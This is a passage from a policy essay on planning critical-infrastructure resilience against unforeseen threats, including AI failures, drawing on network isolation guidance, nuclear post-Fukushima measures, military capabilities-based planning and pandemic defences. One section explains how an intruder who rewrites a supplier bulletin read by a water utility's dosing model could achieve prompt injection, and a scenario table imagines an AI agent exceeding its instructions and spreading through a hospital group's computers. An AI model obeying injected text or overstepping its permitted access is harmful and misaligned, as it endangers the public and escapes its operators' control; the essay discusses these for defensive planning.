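An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. It then identifies the customers who matter most, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a minimum supply for them in physical units, such as millions of gallons of water a day. This minimum serves the same purpose as the bank's six hours, but it limits how far supply may fall instead of how long service may stop. The operator next groups its equipment by how critical and how exposed it is, records every outside connection, and builds points where staff can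 cut those connections.

The last step is a plan for disconnecting in stages. The Australian agency gives the example of a fictional electricity transmission company, which would:

1. stop remote workers from reaching the control systems;
2. stop remote access from inside its own offices;
3. cut all connections between the control systems and the rest of the company;
4. cut the less important connections to other operators' control systems;
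5. isolate the control systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. The early stages cause little disruption, so it can take them on a weak warning and save the last one for a real emergency. This helps with unknown AI risks because a manager who is unsure whether an agent is misbehaving can cut off its access without shutting down the plant.

The agency stresses the difference between separation and isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. An operator can isolate a system if the system keeps working once disconnected. A pump network with its own cables might still stop when disconnected because it gets the time of day from an office server.

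### A general plan with one enemy in mind

CISA's plan does not specify what an attacker would do, but it responds to a particular threat. According to Route Fifty's *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts* (2026), US officials have for years judged that China is infiltrating civilian infrastructure so that it could sabotage those systems during a conflict over Taiwan. Their main evidence is the hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon, which Western agencies attribute to China.

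That threat explains the length of isolation the plan prepares for, its assumption that intruders are already inside, and its inclusion of military bases among the critical customers. It is probably also why the plan is getting attention. CISA's earlier *Shields Ready* campaign aimed to help organisations withstand disruption "regardless of cause", but a busy utility can easily put off such a general appeal. Naming an enemy and a possible war gives its managers a specific reason to present to their board.

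CISA argues that preparing to run cut off also helps in natural disasters, communications outages and equipment failures, according to The National CIO Review's *CISA Launches CI Fortify to Strengthen National Infrastructure Security*. This is largely true, since a plant that can run without the internet can keep running when a storm brings down the lines. The preparation helps less with faults that start inside the plant. If a dosing model on the plant's own computers begins to recommend the wrong dose, disconnecting doesn't correct it, and it cuts off the vendor who might have noticed the error.

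WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from the body through which US water utilities share security information, warns that many utilities cannot completely isolate every site because their pumps and tanks may be miles apart and linked by a telephone company's lines. For such cases, the Australian guide recommends strong encryption over those lines, tougher boundaries and the ability to rebuild systems quickly.

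Money is another problem. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, said in an article reposted on longform.social that the doctrine was right but operators had not made the investment. He sells products that segment networks, so he has an interest in that investment, but the guide supports him on what it involves. An isolated plant needs its own servers, backups, clocks and login systems, and enough staff to do by hand what the connections used to do. It also becomes less secure in some ways, because it misses software updates and staff have to carry files in on USB sticks that may be infected.

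CISA offers to assess operators' plans and has begun a pilot, but the regional offices that would do much of this work have lost many staff. The government has let the agency hire 329 people to fill critical vacancies, and the regional teams are a high priority for these hires. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that a plan for one sector may not suit another. A power company with too little electricity can choose which customers to supply, but water systems are not designed to do this.

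### What nuclear plants bought after Fukushima

The American nuclear industry has already paid for a plan of this kind. Engineers traditionally designed reactors to survive a fixed list of events, known as the *design basis*, which included a large coolant pipe breaking and the worst earthquake and flood expected at the site. The list was careful and usually worked. Regulators had also begun to require preparation for events beyond it. From 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to cope with a total loss of alternating current for a limited period, typically four or eight hours, and after the attacks of September 2001 it ordered them to plan for losing large areas of a site to fire or explosion.

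On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose owner had planned for one less than half that height. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, so operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down.

The NRC made plants recalculate their flood and earthquake risks, but in March 2012 it also ordered them to prepare for a loss of all alternating current and normal access to cooling water, whatever the event. Under those conditions, a plant had to be able to cool its reactor cores, contain radioactive material, and cool its spent fuel pools, at every reactor on the site at once. Plants would rely first on installed equipment, then on portable equipment kept on site, and finally on equipment brought from elsewhere, which had to be enough to maintain these functions indefinitely.

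The industry called its answer FLEX. Plants bought portable pumps, generators, hoses, cables and vehicles for clearing debris, and fitted connection points so that staff could plug the equipment in. They generally keep one more set than the site needs. The industry also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver more equipment to any plant within about 24 hours. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, has estimated that the industry spent about $4 billion on safety after Fukushima, including measures other than FLEX. That is about $40 million for each of roughly 100 reactors.

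This is probably the best precedent for planning against unlisted causes, because a regulator imposed it on a whole industry and the industry bought the equipment. But here too, planners had to consider specific threats. A pump in a shed is useless if a flood reaches the shed, so someone has to decide how big a flood the shed must survive. In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two for a final rule that dropped their staff's proposed requirement to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. The two dissenters thought this defeated much of the rule's purpose.

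Nuclear engineers also had an advantage over AI planners, because they could name three functions that, if maintained, prevent nearly all of the harm a reactor can do to the public. The list for a waterworks is probably almost as short: safe water, enough pressure, and a warning if either is lost. Writing such a list is much harder for a general-purpose AI model, because its possible harms depend on what its customers have connected it to.

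### Making the worst outcome impossible

Portable pumps help after something has gone wrong. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, have a method that tries to remove the worst outcomes beforehand. In a 2007 demonstration, the laboratory's staff used computer commands to open and close a large diesel generator's circuit breakers at the wrong moments, which wrecked the generator.

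*Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021), by Andy Bochman and Sarah Freeman, sets out *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, a four-phase method that assumes a determined attacker will get in. Managers and engineers first list the few events that could cripple the organisation, scoring them on factors such as the area affected, duration, danger to people and cost. They then trace every system, supplier and document that such an event would involve. They don't take the attacker's view until the third phase, when they work out how he could cause the event. Finally, they change the design so that he can't, preferably with something that contains no software.

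Suppose a waterworks treats 10 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, or 20 kilograms a day. US rules limit chlorine to 4 milligrams a litre, averaged over a year. If the works fits a chlorine pump that physically cannot deliver more than 40 kilograms a day, the water cannot go above 4 milligrams a litre at that flow. This holds whether the order for too much chlorine comes from a hacker, a tired operator or an AI model trained on data from a different river, and nobody has to identify the cause or even notice the mistake.

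A small pump gives only limited protection. If the flow falls by half and the pump runs at full speed, the dose reaches 8 milligrams a litre. A small pump also doesn't protect against too little chlorine, which can be more dangerous. The engineers would need to link the pump mechanically to the flow and add an alarm for low doses. The method also depends on the first phase, because the engineers won't fit a smaller pump to prevent a disaster that nobody has listed.

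### Assets inside an AI system

The waterworks could treat its dosing model as a sealed box and limit only its outputs. To protect the model itself, it needs a more detailed list of its assets. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel divide an AI system into eight kinds of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for testing or monitoring the model, the results of those tests, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern the model's design and training).

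Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that existing methods mostly go attack by attack. A defender takes a known attack and checks whether each of its steps could happen in her own product, and she has to go through the product again whenever somebody publishes a new attack. Under their method, the defender starts with the weaknesses in her system and records what each would let an intruder do to which asset, choosing from nine abilities. Four are ways of reading the asset (from seeing everything to observing only that something is in use), four are ways of writing to it, and the last is withholding it. When a new attack appears, she looks up which abilities it needs and checks whether any weakness on her list provides them.

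An attacker's abilities usually get weaker as they spread through the system. Suppose the dosing model reads a supplier's bulletin along with the river data, and an intruder can rewrite the bulletin. He has complete control of the bulletin, but he can only *contribute* to the model's input as a whole, meaning he can add material without seeing the rest. He can only *influence* the recommended dose. These weaker abilities are still enough for prompt injection. The defender has found this without knowing what the intruder would write.

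The method also covers models the operator cannot inspect. She writes down an assumption, for example that an outsider may have influenced the supplier's training data, and treats it throughout the analysis as a weakness of her own. This is more realistic than asking utilities to check, because few will ever see how a commercial model was trained.

The method covers less of the unknown than its name implies, though. An "asset" here is a part of the AI system that an adversary might want to read, change or block, so the method helps with new attacks but gives no reason to look for a model that drifts with nobody attacking it. Each entry also starts from a weakness that somebody has found, so NIST would probably call the method partly vulnerability-oriented. The list of eight doesn't show which outputs matter. A utility has to get that from its own map of what the water supply depends on, which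 would put the recommended dose well above the summary of a personnel meeting.

### When the model is at the other end of the line

The isolation guide treats cloud services as connections to record and, if necessary, cut. A utility that uses a model in a remote data centre to set its chemical doses would therefore lose the model when it isolated its controls, just when its staff were busiest. It might also lose the model without choosing to. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, notes that the Bank of England now counts the leading AI companies among the suppliers that many firms share, and that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt several firms at once.

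One answer is to go back to working by hand, and a utility can calculate whether it has enough trained staff to do so. Suppose it has four treatment plants, and without the model someone would have to check and adjust the dose at each one every hour, taking 15 minutes each time. That would occupy one person around the clock. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts and each person works five, so the utility needs at least five people who know how to do the job, and more to cover illness. If it kept only two after the model arrived, they could cover ten of the 21 shifts. The utility might manage for a weekend, but not for the weeks or months that CISA has in mind.

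The utility could instead run a smaller model on its own computers. UK Finance cites evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be only four to eight months behind the leading ones. That evidence concerns hacking ability, not water treatment, but a model that was good enough for dosing last year should still be good enough. The computers would have to be inside the isolated network, and staff would need to have used the model before the emergency.

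A local model would keep running during isolation, but it would get no updates. The river would keep changing with the seasons, so the longer the isolation lasted, the less the model's training would match the incoming water. The plan would also need a way to switch off the local model and a way to test the water without relying on it.

A third option is a fixed rule, such as a cautious standard dose with extra sampling. It wastes some chemicals and works badly when the river changes suddenly, but a tired operator can follow it from a sheet of paper. This is probably the best backup for most small utilities, and those that can afford the local model could add it.

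If the remote system is an agent that acts, and not just one that advises, staff should cancel its pending work before disconnecting. Cutting the line first could leave its queued instructions to run with nobody able to withdraw them from the supplier's end. Repairs can also depend on remote AI, which is less obvious. Engineers who normally ask an AI assistant how to configure a controller would have to rebuild one without it. The Australian agency recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan, and a utility would be wise to print the repair manuals too.

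### The inventory is never finished

Every method so far depends on knowing what is connected to what, and plans most often go wrong here. *Critical Infrastructure Risk Assessment* (Kiss, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026), a review that also draws on 11 interviews at four European operators, reports that organisations often work with inventories they know to be incomplete.

Mapping is difficult partly for technical reasons. An operator can listen passively to the traffic on its network, but it will miss any device that is silent. It can also send out signals and see which devices answer, but some old industrial equipment shuts down when it receives an unexpected message. So the machines a plant most needs may be too risky to scan. Suppliers are even harder to map, because most operators know little about companies beyond those they buy from directly. The FCA found a similar pattern among financial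 firms. After years of work, some firms' maps covered computers well but other companies poorly.

AI makes the inventory harder to keep accurate. A vendor's routine update can add a remote model to software the utility already owns, and the inventory will still list the program under the same name.

A deliberate shutdown, like the hospitals' morning without a data centre, would expose some of these gaps. The Australian agency recommends testing all the vital systems together, since testing only some may miss dependencies, but the Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks that their tests should not create a material risk of disruption. Both are reasonable. To limit disruption, a bank could start with a simulation or a test on a quiet Sunday, and a waterworks could run its test when the tanks are full. A test will reveal the hidden model if the software stops without it, but if the software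 silently falls back on an old setting, staff could miss the model and believe they had passed.

An operator can also reduce the harm from gaps in its inventory by blocking every network connection except those on a short approved list. Any connection that staff forget to approve then stops working, and the control room can report the problem during a test, whereas if staff tried to list every connection and cut only the dangerous ones, any they forgot would stay open to an intruder during a war.

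## Building capabilities that serve many cases

A plant that blocks every unapproved network connection has some protection against intruders nobody has imagined. Capabilities-based planners look for similar protection against unforeseen threats in everything they buy, from staff training to stockpiles. It is hard to tell a useful general ability from an expensive one with a vague purpose, and US military planners have argued over how to do so for about thirty years.

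### The two-war yardstick

From the 1960s until the end of the century, the Pentagon sized its forces against a *bounding threat*. Planners picked the most demanding war they might plausibly face, worked out what would win it, and assumed that the same forces could handle anything smaller. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND monograph for the Pentagon, Paul Davis called this a trick that worked for a long time. The Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to fight it turned out fairly versatile.

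After the Soviet Union collapsed, planners needed something else to measure forces against. Les Aspin, later Bill Clinton's first defense secretary, had devised a unit called the "Desert Storm Equivalent", roughly the force that fought Iraq in 1991, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review*. His 1993 review settled on planning for two regional wars at nearly the same time, an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of the South. For one such war, planners allowed four or five Army divisions, ten Air Force fighter wings, 100 heavy bombers and four or five aircraft carrier groups, plus marines and special forces.

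The Pentagon presented both wars as illustrations, not predictions, and said that the country usually deters the wars it plans for and fights others. But GAO found that the department's 1994 guidance included a two-war scenario, with force levels and deployment schedules, for officials to use in working out programmes and budgets. People tend to stop treating a scenario as an illustration once their budgets depend on it.

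The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a warning from the defence analyst Dov Zakheim that the United States was far more likely to face several small conflicts at once, like those in Haiti and Rwanda, than another Gulf War. American forces went to Haiti and Rwanda, then to Bosnia and Kosovo, and after September 2001 to Afghanistan. North Korea has not invaded the South, and although the United States did fight Iraq again, *Bad Idea* (2017), an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the United States was the one that invaded.

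The favoured scenarios had also narrowed ideas about what to buy. Davis (2007), in *Rethinking Defense Planning*, recalled that air power did so well in those scenarios, and in the Gulf and the Balkans, that many planners around 2000 wanted to cut the Army by another fifth. A few years later the Pentagon was enlarging its ground forces and rushing to buy heavy vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The 2003 invasion of Iraq went about as well as anyone had hoped, but the military had not prepared properly for the occupation, partly because key policymakers insisted it would not be a problem.

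The two-war planners did a little better than this record suggests. Preparation may have deterred North Korea, so the absence of a war there isn't evidence that planning for one was a mistake. The forces built for a short desert war also won one. The planners' main mistake was assuming that forces able to win big wars could also handle small ones.

### From a long list of wars to a short list of jobs

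Davis's alternative also begins with a list of threats. He named fifteen conflicts to which the United States might send forces, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, an intervention to stop killing in "the next Kosovo" and an American invasion to overthrow a hostile government. He gave no details because he thought such a list was useful only for broadening the imagination.

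He then looked for jobs that recurred across the list and would not get done without attention from the top. He ended up with seven "operational challenges", including halting an invading army quickly and destroying mobile missile launchers immediately. He describes each as a job because ordering more aircraft or bandwidth does not show whether the forces could do what a president asked of them. He left out whatever the armed services would do anyway, because he thought it would be silly for a defense secretary to spend time urging the Air Force to control the skies.

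His worked example is the early halt. The aim is to stop an invading army within about 100 km, which is roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground covers 40 to 100 km a day, so the defender has between one day and two and a half. Davis breaks the job into four parts:

- Commanders need working surveillance and communications.
- Aircraft, missiles and supplies have to be within reach.
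- Somebody has to suppress the enemy's air defences or find a way round them.
- The aircraft then have to destroy enough of the moving columns to stop the army.

The halt fails if any part of it fails, but he leaves open how to carry out each part. A pilot can destroy an anti-aircraft battery, slip past it in a stealthy aircraft or fire from beyond its range, and a planner who specified only one of these would restrict the commander for no reason.

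Davis thought the Pentagon did the next step worst. Its analysts usually studied one war in great detail with most of the assumptions fixed. He wanted them to use a simple model and vary the assumptions thousands of times, to find out when a force succeeds and when it fails. The table below is a simplified version of his calculation. It assumes that the army stops once it has lost 1,000 armoured vehicles, and that aircraft can do nothing until somebody has dealt with the air defences.

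| Army's speed (km a day) | Days lost to air defences | Vehicles destroyed per aircraft per day | Aircraft needed to halt the army within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 4 | About 135 |
| 35 | 1 | 8 | About 70 |
| 70 | 1 | 4 | About 580 |
| 70 | 0 | 4 | 175 |
| 35 | 5 | 4 | No number is enough |

In the first row, the army takes just under 2.9 days to cover 100 km. The aircraft lose one of those days, so each has time to destroy between seven and eight vehicles. In Davis's fuller model, the aircraft meet the goal under similar assumptions when at least 100 are in place on the first day and more arrive daily. In the last row, the army travels 175 km before the first strike.

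A planner who fixed the army's speed at 35 km a day might buy 135 aircraft and decide that was enough. One who varied the speed would see that against a fast army, getting rid of the lost day is worth about 400 aircraft. That is a reason to spend on stealth, standoff missiles and a headquarters that is already running when the war starts, and the planner could not have found it by studying a single scenario. Davis also thought that the old scenarios were less of a worst case than people believed. They assumed a very large enemy army, which takes time to assemble, so they also gave the defender plenty of warning.

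Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008), in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*, added that planners should choose test cases that together strain every ability that matters. A force that passes them all will quite likely suit a real crisis, even one that resembles none of them.

Planners then have to choose within a budget. Davis illustrates this with invented scores for six possible purchases, rated out of ten on their value in two kinds of war, in managing the force and in influencing other countries. A $50 million package of small smart bombs and a $600 million squadron of F-22 fighters both score 6.2, so the bombs go first. He suggests repeating the exercise from about three points of view, such as those of somebody worried about next year's wars and somebody worried about a great power in twenty years, and looking for purchases that rank high every time. This seems a good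 test, because nobody has to settle which worry is right. His method favors cheap purchases, since he divides the whole score by the cost and the existing force already scores 5 with no new spending. Counting only the improvement narrows the gaps but leaves the order unchanged.

He refuses to base how much is enough on how likely each war is, since some wars are unlikely only because the country is ready for them. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A hostile government may leave a water company alone if it knows the company can recover in an hour, but the ability to recover quickly doesn't make a dosing model less likely to drift.

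### Whether there is anything to argue about

The US Department of Defense adopted the approach in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, published less than three weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Officials wrote that they could not know who would threaten the country decades ahead but could anticipate how an enemy might fight. They also kept the older standard of being able to defeat attacks in two theatres at overlapping times.

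Davis thought the usual contrast with "threat-based planning" was misleading. Nobody, he wrote, would seriously propose spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. In his approach, planners think about threats all the time, but he objected to depending on one or two fixed scenarios. CSIS agreed fifteen years later, calling the dispute "largely false" and blaming the confusion partly on the 2001 review, which it thought had described the idea extraordinarily badly.

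They are right about the definitions, but the other side's complaints were about a real problem. *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I* (Johnson, 2022) collects several of them. Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, thought the Pentagon had lost track of its enemy but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". Johnson, a retired Army colonel at RAND, explains how this can happen. Planners with no particular enemy in mind measure their weapons against an imaginary one, decades from now, that has the best of everything. No weapon is ever good enough to beat that enemy, so planners can always justify the next one.

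A general ability has no obvious point at which there is enough of it, so officials who want more can always find a reason. Davis's definition of capabilities-based planning guards against this by requiring planners to choose within a budget, and a planner who skips that step has not followed his method. But it is the easiest step to skip, and Davis later observed that whenever officials try to cancel a well-funded programme, its supporters in Congress react fiercely. The older threat-based method was open to the same abuse. *The Next National Defense Strategy* (Hoffman 2025) quotes a commission that complained in 1997 that the two-war rule might have become "a means of justifying the current force structure".

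Another complaint is that the method displaces strategy. The Air Force officer Michael Pietrucha thought it ignored the culture, geography and strategy of any actual opponent in favour of technology. In Johnson's example, a missile with a range of a thousand miles could hit Moscow from NATO territory, and the Russians might well treat it as a nuclear threat, but the same missile fired at China from Guam would fall into the Pacific. A planner who asked only for "longer range" would miss both problems. But this is an argument against planning without any cases, which Davis also opposed. A planner who tested the missile against cases in both the Baltic states and Taiwan would quickly find that one range does not suit both.

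Johnson argues mainly that the time for this approach has passed. He accepts that it was unavoidable when the United States had no serious rival, and that some of the research it encouraged remains useful. Now that China and Russia are known rivals, he wants planners to go back to planning for a particular place, adversary and set of enemy weapons. The columnist Ralph Peters had made the point more bluntly during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, comparing the Pentagon to a man who buys flood insurance while his hilltop house is on fire.

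*Threats or Capabilities?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), the editorial that quotes Peters, gives the best short reply. At Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defense secretary in March 1989, he and the senators discussed possible threats, and nobody mentioned Iraq. When the United States fought Iraq in 1991, Cheney had the F-117 stealth fighter because Harold Brown, defense secretary in the late 1970s, had started the programme. Brown could not have known whom it would be used against. The magazine, which speaks for Air Force supporters and so has an interest in advanced aircraft, concluded that neither planning around threats nor planning around capabilities was good enough alone.

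Planners who know the rival may still not know how it will fight. Lee (2025), in *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario*, argues that American planning has narrowed again, this time to a large Chinese landing on Taiwan. She thinks preparing for the landing is sensible, but worries that focusing on one short, decisive war at sea and in the air skews what the Pentagon buys and may lead it to overlook a long war, strikes on American ports or a conflict in the Indian Ocean. It also lets China concentrate its efforts, since a rival that knows what the other side is preparing for has less need to hedge. According to Hudson Institute's *The Pentagon Needs to Rethink Its Worst-Case Scenarios Against China and Russia*, Pentagon planners assume that forces able to defeat an invasion could also handle a long blockade of Japan's southwestern islands, and China and Russia are deliberately developing ways to avoid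 the wars that American forces have prepared for.

Lee recommends capabilities-based planning as a complement to the Taiwan scenario. Hoffman also thinks that a force shaped for Taiwan may suit other crises badly, but would size the military for six missions in order of priority, starting with homeland defence. Byman's *Wartime Footing* (2026) proposes returning to a two-war rule, for China and Russia. A war outside the plan can also use up capabilities the plan needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Iran War Taught China About Fighting the United States* treats the war with Iran as evidence that American capabilities are finite and that using them reduces readiness, which matters to anyone counting on them for Taiwan.

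The objection that planners already know their rivals is weakest for AI. They can name some hostile governments, but a model that misbehaves on its own is not an established rival with a history they can study. The objection that planners can invent an enemy to justify any purchase is stronger for AI, because they can credit a future system with any ability. Keeping the scenarios concrete therefore matters a great deal.

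### Six AI scenarios

The six scenarios below are invented. They differ in whether anybody intends the harm, how quickly people would notice it, and what they would lose. The abilities are:

- *manual operation*, meaning staff who can run a plant without AI or outside connections;
- *rapid patching*, meaning the repair of faulty software, or a return to an earlier version, within days;
- *incident reporting*, a duty to tell a central body about failures and near misses;
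- *independent evaluators*, who can test an AI model without relying on the company that made it;
- *protective equipment* for essential workers, such as respirators.

The ratings are rough judgements, and another planner would change some of them.

| Scenario | Manual operation | Rapid patching | Incident reporting | Independent evaluators | Protective equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers use AI to break into hundreds of waterworks in a week | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | None |
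| A dosing model shared by hundreds of utilities starts giving slightly wrong doses | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | None |
| An AI agent exceeds its instructions and spreads through a hospital group's computers | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | None |
| Somebody uses AI to help make and release an airborne pathogen | None | None | Some | Some | Strong |
| The main supplier of AI models is offline for a month | Strong | None | Some | None | None |
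| Convincing forgeries of officials' voices spread on the eve of an election | None | None | Some | Some | None |

Incident reporting is the only ability that helps in every row, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't repair anything. A government that funded only reporting would have excellent records of its disasters but no means of repairing the damage. Similarly, commanders in Davis's early halt needed surveillance, but surveillance could not stop tanks.

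Protective equipment has the opposite problem. It helps only in the pathogen row, so a planner who added up the columns would drop it first, even though it is the only strong entry in that row and the row could easily be the deadliest of the six. Manual operation also needs more people on site, and a pathogen would make those people sick. A waterworks that had trained its staff to run the pumps by hand, and relied on this for every emergency, would struggle to keep running during an outbreak unless it could also keep them well.

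The election row has no strong entry, which points to an ability missing from the list, such as a channel through which officials can prove that an announcement is theirs. A set of scenarios drawn only from cyber attacks would not have revealed this gap. The six scenarios could miss other gaps in the same way, and no choice of scenarios can guarantee that the next AI emergency will resemble any of them.

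Each row also needs testing under different assumptions, as Davis tested the early halt. Suppose a faulty update to the shared dosing model reaches 400 utilities and nobody notices for five days. If the supplier has 20 engineers who can each restore eight utilities a day, the repairs take another two and a half days, and the last town gets the right dose seven and a half days after the update.

Doubling the number of engineers would cut that to six and a quarter days. A reporting duty that let somebody spot the pattern after one day would cut it to three and a half, with no extra engineers. If the fault stopped the pumps instead, every utility would notice within the hour, so the reporting duty would save almost no time and extra engineers would be the better investment. Which capability to build first depends on how visible the failure is. Nobody knows that in advance, so it is probably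 worth having some of both.

Davis would add that somebody also has to be able to put the parts together quickly. During the Gulf War, the military had to create an overnight delivery service for critical spare parts, called Desert Express, because its existing services were inadequate. In an AI emergency, the evaluators might work for one government agency, the engineers for a supplier and the operators for hundreds of separate towns, and they may never have spoken to each other. Having them practice handling a simulated failure together might add more than a sixth column would.

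### Named pathogens and general defences

Governments already keep both kinds of defence against pandemics, so the pathogen row is a good place to compare them.

Research on a listed disease can help against an unlisted relative. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed the diseases that most urgently needed research, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, MERS and SARS, along with "disease X". Scientists who studied MERS had by then learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Vaccine makers used the same technique against Covid, and Moderna settled on its design two days after the genome was published in January 2020. But regulators did not approve a fully tested Covid vaccine until December, and until then people had to rely on other measures.

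Health agencies have since shifted their focus from single pathogens towards families. In 2024, scientists advising the WHO reviewed 1,652 pathogens and recommended studying representatives of each family, so that researchers would have a head start on related pathogens. The UK Health Security Agency published a guide to 24 priority families in March 2025. Like planning for fifteen wars instead of two, this is a clear improvement because it covers more threats. It helps less against a deliberate attacker, because a person who used AI to help design a pathogen could also read the list and choose one that existing vaccines and tests would miss, much as the Hudson Institute expects China to avoid the wars that the Pentagon has prepared for.

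Other defences ask much less of the planner's foresight:

| Defence | What planners must know in advance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled vaccine | The pathogen | Little use against anything unrelated |
| Broad vaccine | The family | Hard to develop, and few exist |
| Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine | Nothing, but they need the pathogen's genome | Testing and production take months |
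| Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or swabs | Nothing | Can miss a pathogen while few people carry it |
| Respirators and filtered air | That it spreads through the air | No use against food, water or insects |

The last row shows that "works against any pathogen" is always a slight exaggeration. A respirator filters particles whatever virus they carry, but its designers still assumed that the virus would spread through the air. The UK's decision to plan for all five routes of infection in its 2026 risk register is useful because it helps officials see which routes a general defence does not cover.

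Recent American policy shows that two defences that both sound general can compete. In May 2025 the US health department announced a programme to develop broad vaccines from whole, chemically inactivated viruses, starting with influenza and coronaviruses. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that broader vaccines would remain more effective as viruses mutate.

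That may turn out to be right for the families that the new vaccines cover. For an unlisted pathogen, though, the main attraction of mRNA is speed rather than breadth, because a factory can make a vaccine against something new by changing the genetic sequence and leaving most of the process alone. Giving up some of that flexibility for broader protection against influenza is a reasonable bet if the next pandemic is influenza. Britain made the same bet before 2020. A planner worried about AI-assisted design would want to keep both the flexibility and the broader protection.

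Simple measures can also stop an outbreak together when none of them could alone. Suppose that each person infected with a new airborne disease passes it to three others. If cleaner indoor air halved that number to 1.5, or respirators cut it by 40% to 1.8, the outbreak would still grow. With both, the number would be 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink, even before anyone had named the disease or developed a vaccine. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Trials of masks in everyday life have given mixed results, partly because many people wear them badly or take them off at home.

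Speed also matters a great deal, which favours supplies already in stock. Modelling cited in the Covid inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Workers who already have respirators can use them on the first day, before officials agree on what the disease is.

Respirators are probably a better choice for essential workers than for the public, since an employer can train a small group and check that they wear them. If a water company had 200 people who must work on site, and each used one disposable respirator a shift for five shifts a week, it would need 26,000 for six months, all of which would have an expiry date. Two hundred reusable rubber respirators would do the same job with a much smaller supply of replacement filters. The company would still have to check that each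 one fits, replace the filters when they age and make sure that workers on every shift know where the respirators are stored.

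## Dividing a budget between likely threats and vital assets

A water company that spends money on respirators has less for stored water or network monitoring, so someone has to decide how much to spend on each. DHS has long used a formula to help with such decisions, and much of the debate among specialists about dividing a security budget has focused on that formula.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

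The formula is:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Risk is the product of the three. If a waterworks has a 10% chance of being attacked this year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cause a $40 million loss, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $2 million. A treasurer can compare that with the figure for a bridge or a hospital.

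This formula takes its first number from the threat-centric planner and its last from the asset-centric planner, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement over a cause that nobody has listed. Nobody has a probability to enter for such a cause, and an analyst who enters zero gets a risk of zero, however large the loss would be.

The formula works well for floods. Engineers used this kind of calculation on the Thames in the nineteenth century, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The reviewers judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be close to the best available. Such models draw on long records, and the timing of a hurricane doesn't depend on whether the pumps are working.

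An attacker might choose when to strike. Suppose the waterworks is short of staff for half the year, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time then but only 10% of the time otherwise. The average is still 50%, but an attacker who knows the staff schedule will wait for a shortage, which raises the risk from $2 million to $3.6 million. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula does not adjust for terms that rise and fall together in this way.

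Cox also objected that the risks to separate sites can't simply be added together. If two waterworks can supply each other's customers, losing both does far more harm than the sum of losing each alone. He argued that a ranking by risk is a poor guide to spending, because money may do little to reduce the largest risk, and that the numbers are partly matters of opinion. He also thought it a mistake to assign probabilities to an intelligent attacker's actions, because the attacker will adjust to whatever he learns. He preferred a two-stage calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those replies in mind.

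The National Research Council largely agreed. It accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but called multiplying them "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that changes one of the three changes the others. It also questioned the precision of some results. One method gave a downtown area of Chicago a score of 52.48 before some hypothetical improvements and 68.78 after them, which its designers reported as a 31.06% fall in vulnerability. The Council pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, their true order could be the reverse.

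The department's own grant-makers had already shifted some of their focus from threats to assets. In 2008 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which belongs to DHS, awarded more than $7 billion in grants, over half of it through programmes that used some form of risk analysis. FEMA did not have the staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them. Most of these programmes gave threat 20% of the weight and consequence 80%. Some cut threat to 10%, partly to make the ranking depend less on assumptions about threats in case of a new kind of attack.

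Population dominated the consequence figure, so FEMA allocated money roughly by population. The reviewers thought FEMA had chosen the weights ad hoc and wanted outside experts to check them. The criticism was fair, but a low weight on threat is a sensible precaution against unlisted causes. It doesn't protect unlisted targets, such as a small software company, based in a small town, that many large cities depend on.

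### An opponent who answers the defence

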